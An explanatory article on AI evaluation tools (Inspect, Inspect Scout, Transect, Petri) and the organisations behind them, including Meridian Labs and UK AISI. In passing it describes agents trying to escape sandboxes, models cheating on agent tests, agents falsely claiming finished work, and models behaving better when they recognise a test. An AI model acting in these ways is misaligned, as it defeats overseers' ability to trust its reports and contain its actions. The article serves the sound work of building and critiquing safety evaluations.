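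AISI later made Apollo's reasons sound slightly more favourable than they were. In *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, it wrote that Apollo had cited features that would have taken months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents and tools for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), but Apollo had given these as examples of features it expected Inspect to add.

### Contributors and users

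J.J. counted more than 50 contributors to Inspect in November 2024, including people at other AI safety institutes and at AI companies. By his lecture to Husain's students in mid-2025 there were more than 100 from outside the project, and in June 2026 AISI reported more than 240 in all. These totals show growing interest, but they don't measure how many people used Inspect, because they include anyone who corrected a single line and leave out people who run it every day without changing the code.

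There is no comparable count of users. J.J. said in the lecture that AISI used Inspect for nearly all its automated evaluations. Husain lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "Grok" (presumably xAI, which develops the Grok models) among the companies that had adopted it, but does not say how much of their testing relied on it. By August 2025 AISI had also helped Apollo, the research organisation METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt Inspect's sandboxes.

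### Statements on AI risk

J.J. has said little in public about the dangers of AI. The fullest text on the subject under his name, the 2024 OpenUK case study, lists AISI's main concerns as cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and the autonomy of AI systems. Its examples of dangerous uses are cyber attacks and obtaining complex biological information.

The case study also mentions self-improvement by AI models, which might eventually let them evade human oversight. It calls this topic "still somewhat speculative" and presents AISI's decision to study it as forward-thinking.

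These sentences are weak evidence of J.J.'s personal opinions. The case study is written in the third person from the institute's perspective, and praises the institute as "a thought leader in AI safety". His comment in 2022 that technologists were going "a little too fast" is better evidence of his own views, though he made it before he worked on evaluations.

The case study's main argument is that open source makes safety testing more trustworthy, because independent researchers can check AISI's methods and results. This is more convincing for the methods, since anyone can read Inspect's code. Checking a particular result also requires the test questions and access to the same model, and it helps to have the logs.

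The risk can no longer be described simply as speculative. AI companies now use their own models for much of their programming and a growing share of their research, which is a partial form of self-improvement, although people still direct the work. AISI has also moved from discussing the evasion of oversight to testing for it. In August 2025 its greatest concern about sandboxes was still that agents would damage something by accident, but it was already running tests in which agents deliberately tried to escape, and researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes on their own initiative. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that measures how well agents can break out. Inspect's current documentation tells users to expect that a capable model may gain full administrator rights inside its container.

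## Meridian Labs and the spread of Inspect, 2025 and 2026

J.J. is a founder of Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops Inspect with UK AISI. In June 2026, AISI described him as "founder at Meridian Labs" beside his statement about why he created Inspect. It did not say when he founded the organisation, whether he had co-founders, or who funds it.

By early 2026, Meridian was developing much of the software around Inspect. AISI's documentation listed seven extensions by Meridian, including a plug-in for a popular code editor, a tool for charting results, and a package that runs the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI inside Inspect.

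With Meridian involved, Inspect no longer depends on one government body. Meridian is a nonprofit and, unlike Posit, has no shareholders who could sell it, but it can still run out of money.

### What a score leaves out

AISI usually reports an agent's results as an average pass rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completed its task. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says this is useful but can hide important differences. Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 tasks, but one admits its 40 failures and the other claims to have finished all 100. They have the same pass rate, but the second would be much riskier to rely on. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* raises this possibility and notes that agent tests depend on a lot of other software, any of which may contain bugs.

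The research organisation Transluce traced one misleading score to its cause in *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026). Two OpenAI coding models from 2025 attempted tasks at a command line, and the newer one, GPT-5.1 Codex, scored 11.4 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex. Transluce compared the transcripts with its own software, Docent, and found that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of cases, against 29% for the older one. The newer model tended to start long jobs, such as training another model, and the instructions did not mention a time limit.

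On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. This suggests that the original gap had more to do with the time limit than with skill. It doesn't prove that the newer model was better overall, because the comparison leaves out the slowest tasks.

A score can also be too high because a model cheated. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found models cheating on its agent tests, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how AI tools for reading transcripts helped the center find and fix such cases.

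### Inspect Scout

A person can read a few short transcripts, but one long run may fill hundreds of pages. Meridian's Inspect Scout searches transcripts with small programs called scanners. Some scanners collect facts recorded in the transcript, such as how many tokens (pieces of text) the model produced at each step. Others use a language model to answer a question about the transcript, such as whether the agent claimed success without checking its work. A researcher can run the same scanner over a set of transcripts, and Scout stores the results.

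A model used to read transcripts can be wrong, and the answers may change if the researcher picks another model, rewords the question or divides the transcript differently. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn in *Transect* that many such choices, each defensible, can together lead to a finding that nobody else can reproduce.

### Transect

Their answer is Transect, an open-source package built on Scout. AISI released it on 7 October 2026 with Meridian's support. J.J. is not among the paper's four authors, three of whom work at AISI and one, Alexandra Abbas, at Meridian.

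Transect numbers the main agent's outputs in order, so everything in the run can be placed on one timeline. It then runs the scanners, stores their results in tables and produces an interactive report. A reviewer can see, for instance, that the agent changed direction soon after a person sent it a message, and can click through to that part of the transcript.

The user first writes a specification that describes the task and defines the categories for the judge model. All evaluations of the same kind can share one specification. Transect also records the judge model's name and answers, so another researcher can inspect the choices behind a result.

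The judge can label the same output several times to show how stable its labels are. Suppose it labels an output five times, choosing "debugging" four times and "writing up" once. Transect compares every pair of labels:

```
pairs of labels     = (5 × 4) / 2 = 10
pairs that differ   = 4 × 1 = 4
disagreement        = 4 / 10 = 0.4
```

The report marks outputs with high disagreement in darker grey, so that the reviewer knows where to be careful.

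Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a test of whether an agent can do AI research. The agent received a brief based on a finished but unpublished paper by human researchers, and had to write its own paper. The research problem was to detect when a change in incoming data would make a certain kind of model less accurate, without raising false alarms over harmless changes. A human operator could solve practical problems through a chat but did not direct the research. The main agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, launched 79 helper agents, which generated 89% of the roughly 13 million tokens the agents produced.

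The run began with a long period of sorting out permissions and tools. Later the agent alternated between building and running tests, and then between writing and reviewing the paper. The judge classified only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses, 56 as reflecting and 27 as interpreting evidence. By Transect's count, the run spent 14.5 million tokens on new work. Writing and self-review took 10.7 million of these, or about 74%, and coming up with a solution took about 22,000, or 0.15%.

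The agent's references also looked weaker than those in the human paper. Pilditch and colleagues searched for both sets in three databases of research papers:

| | Agent's paper | Human paper |
|---|---|---|
| References cited | 46 | 69 |
| Found in a database | 20 | 60 |
| Matched by title only | 8 | 5 |
| Not confirmed | 18 | 4 |

The databases are incomplete, so an unconfirmed reference may still be real. But someone would have to check 18 references by hand in the agent's paper, compared with four in the other.

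The finding about hypotheses is less certain. The judge gave each output a single label, so it may have missed an idea that came up during debugging. It was consistent, choosing the same label all five times for about 82% of outputs, but five readings by one model can repeat the same mistake. The judge was also the same model as the agent, Claude Opus 4.7. Pilditch and colleagues had no labels from human experts to check the judge's labels against.

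Even if the labels are right, one run can't show whether the agent preferred writing to thinking or whether the test led it to favor writing. Most of the operator's messages came while the agent was dealing with permissions and other practical obstacles. Pilditch and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a different setup, for example one that makes the agent compare several ideas before it starts to write.

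Transect was less successful at explaining how the agents worked together. It found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, and two-thirds of these involved the paper's folder. It could not determine the purpose of 558 of them, partly because the transcript did not record enough about what the agents exchanged.

### Petri

Scout and Transect analyse completed tests. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, creates tests for worrying behaviour such as deception or help with harmful requests. Anthropic has used it to test every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

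In Petri, an auditor model tests a target model and a judge model scores the result, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The auditor starts from a short instruction called a seed. With one of the more than 170 built-in seeds, it tests whether the target is sycophantic towards a user in a manic episode, telling them what they want to hear. The auditor invents this user, writes the target's background instructions and then plays the user in a conversation of up to 30 turns. It can also simulate the tools the target tries to use.

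If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. This makes Petri good at finding bad behaviour, but its results don't show how often that behaviour would occur with ordinary users, who can't remove a refusal from the conversation.

When the conversation ends, the judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in measures. A high score is usually bad, though a few measures are for admirable behaviour. The judge has to explain each score and cite the messages that support it, so that a human reviewer can check it.

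Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian on 7 May 2026, when version 3.0 came out. The new version separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify one without changing the other. An add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by running the target with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Version 3.0 also works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Meridian now develops Petri with AISI's Red Team.

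### Petri's independence

Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral and credible. It compared the transfer to its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data.

The transfer makes sense because a company that writes the tests for its competitors could choose scenarios in which its own models do well, and competitors would suspect this even if it never happened. Judging by its published work, Meridian has no AI model of its own to promote.

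However, independence also depends on money. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Meridian makes the tool and need not run the tests, but its users have the same reason to ask who funds it. When Anthropic announced the transfer, it called Meridian a nonprofit but did not mention its funding. Anthropic also acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about both the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science.

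Meridian's most visible ties are to AISI, through J.J. and the two organizations' joint work on Inspect, Petri and Transect. These ties make it less likely that an AI company controls the tools, though a government also has its own interests.

Petri's open code reduces the need to trust Meridian, because anyone can read the seeds and scoring instructions, look for bias, change them and run the tests again. Users can also easily choose which models act as auditor and judge. In Meridian Labs' examples, two Claude models audit and judge a model from OpenAI, so users who copy the examples will get scores from Anthropic's models, even though Anthropic no longer runs the project. To see how much the choice of judge matters, users could have models from several companies score the same transcripts. The judges could all agree and still be wrong, so people would also need to check some of the scores.

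A model may also notice that it is in a test and behave better than usual. Petri measures signs of this and can filter out unrealistic messages from the auditor. Dish should help too, although outsiders may not have access to the real instructions and software it needs. None of these methods would reliably catch a model that recognised a test and gave no sign of it, whoever owned Petri.

### Adoption by late 2026

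METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, uses Inspect for its evaluations. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of its technical staff, told UK AISI that Inspect was "absolutely central" to them. METR has built an open-source platform on Inspect for running evaluations in the cloud, and it contributes code to Inspect. METR's work also matters to AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

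Among the companies, Anthropic's use of Inspect is the easiest to establish, because Petri runs on it. According to its *Community Evals*, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, defines benchmarks on its site in a file format based on Inspect's so that other people can reproduce the tests. Groq, Transluce and others have made extensions to Inspect.

Several governments use the software as well. *Inspect Evals*, a Manifund funding page written by the maintainers of that collection of ready-made tests, lists AISI and CAISI among the users. AISI says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxes but does not name them. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it showed a network of government institutes its Engineering Playbook, a guide to building an evaluation system around Inspect. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*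 (2026) lists ten members of the network, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, though not all of them necessarily use Inspect.

Organisations that use the same software may still report results in ways that others cannot compare. In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever to collect in a common format results that had been scattered across papers, leaderboards, blog posts and the logs of different programs. On 22 September, Ghosh (2026) announced in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* that AISI was working with the coalition to make benchmark results reproducible.

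Results need to include details of the test as well as the score. OpenAI cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. Two laboratories could run the same test on the same model with the same version of Inspect and get very different scores if they set different token limits.
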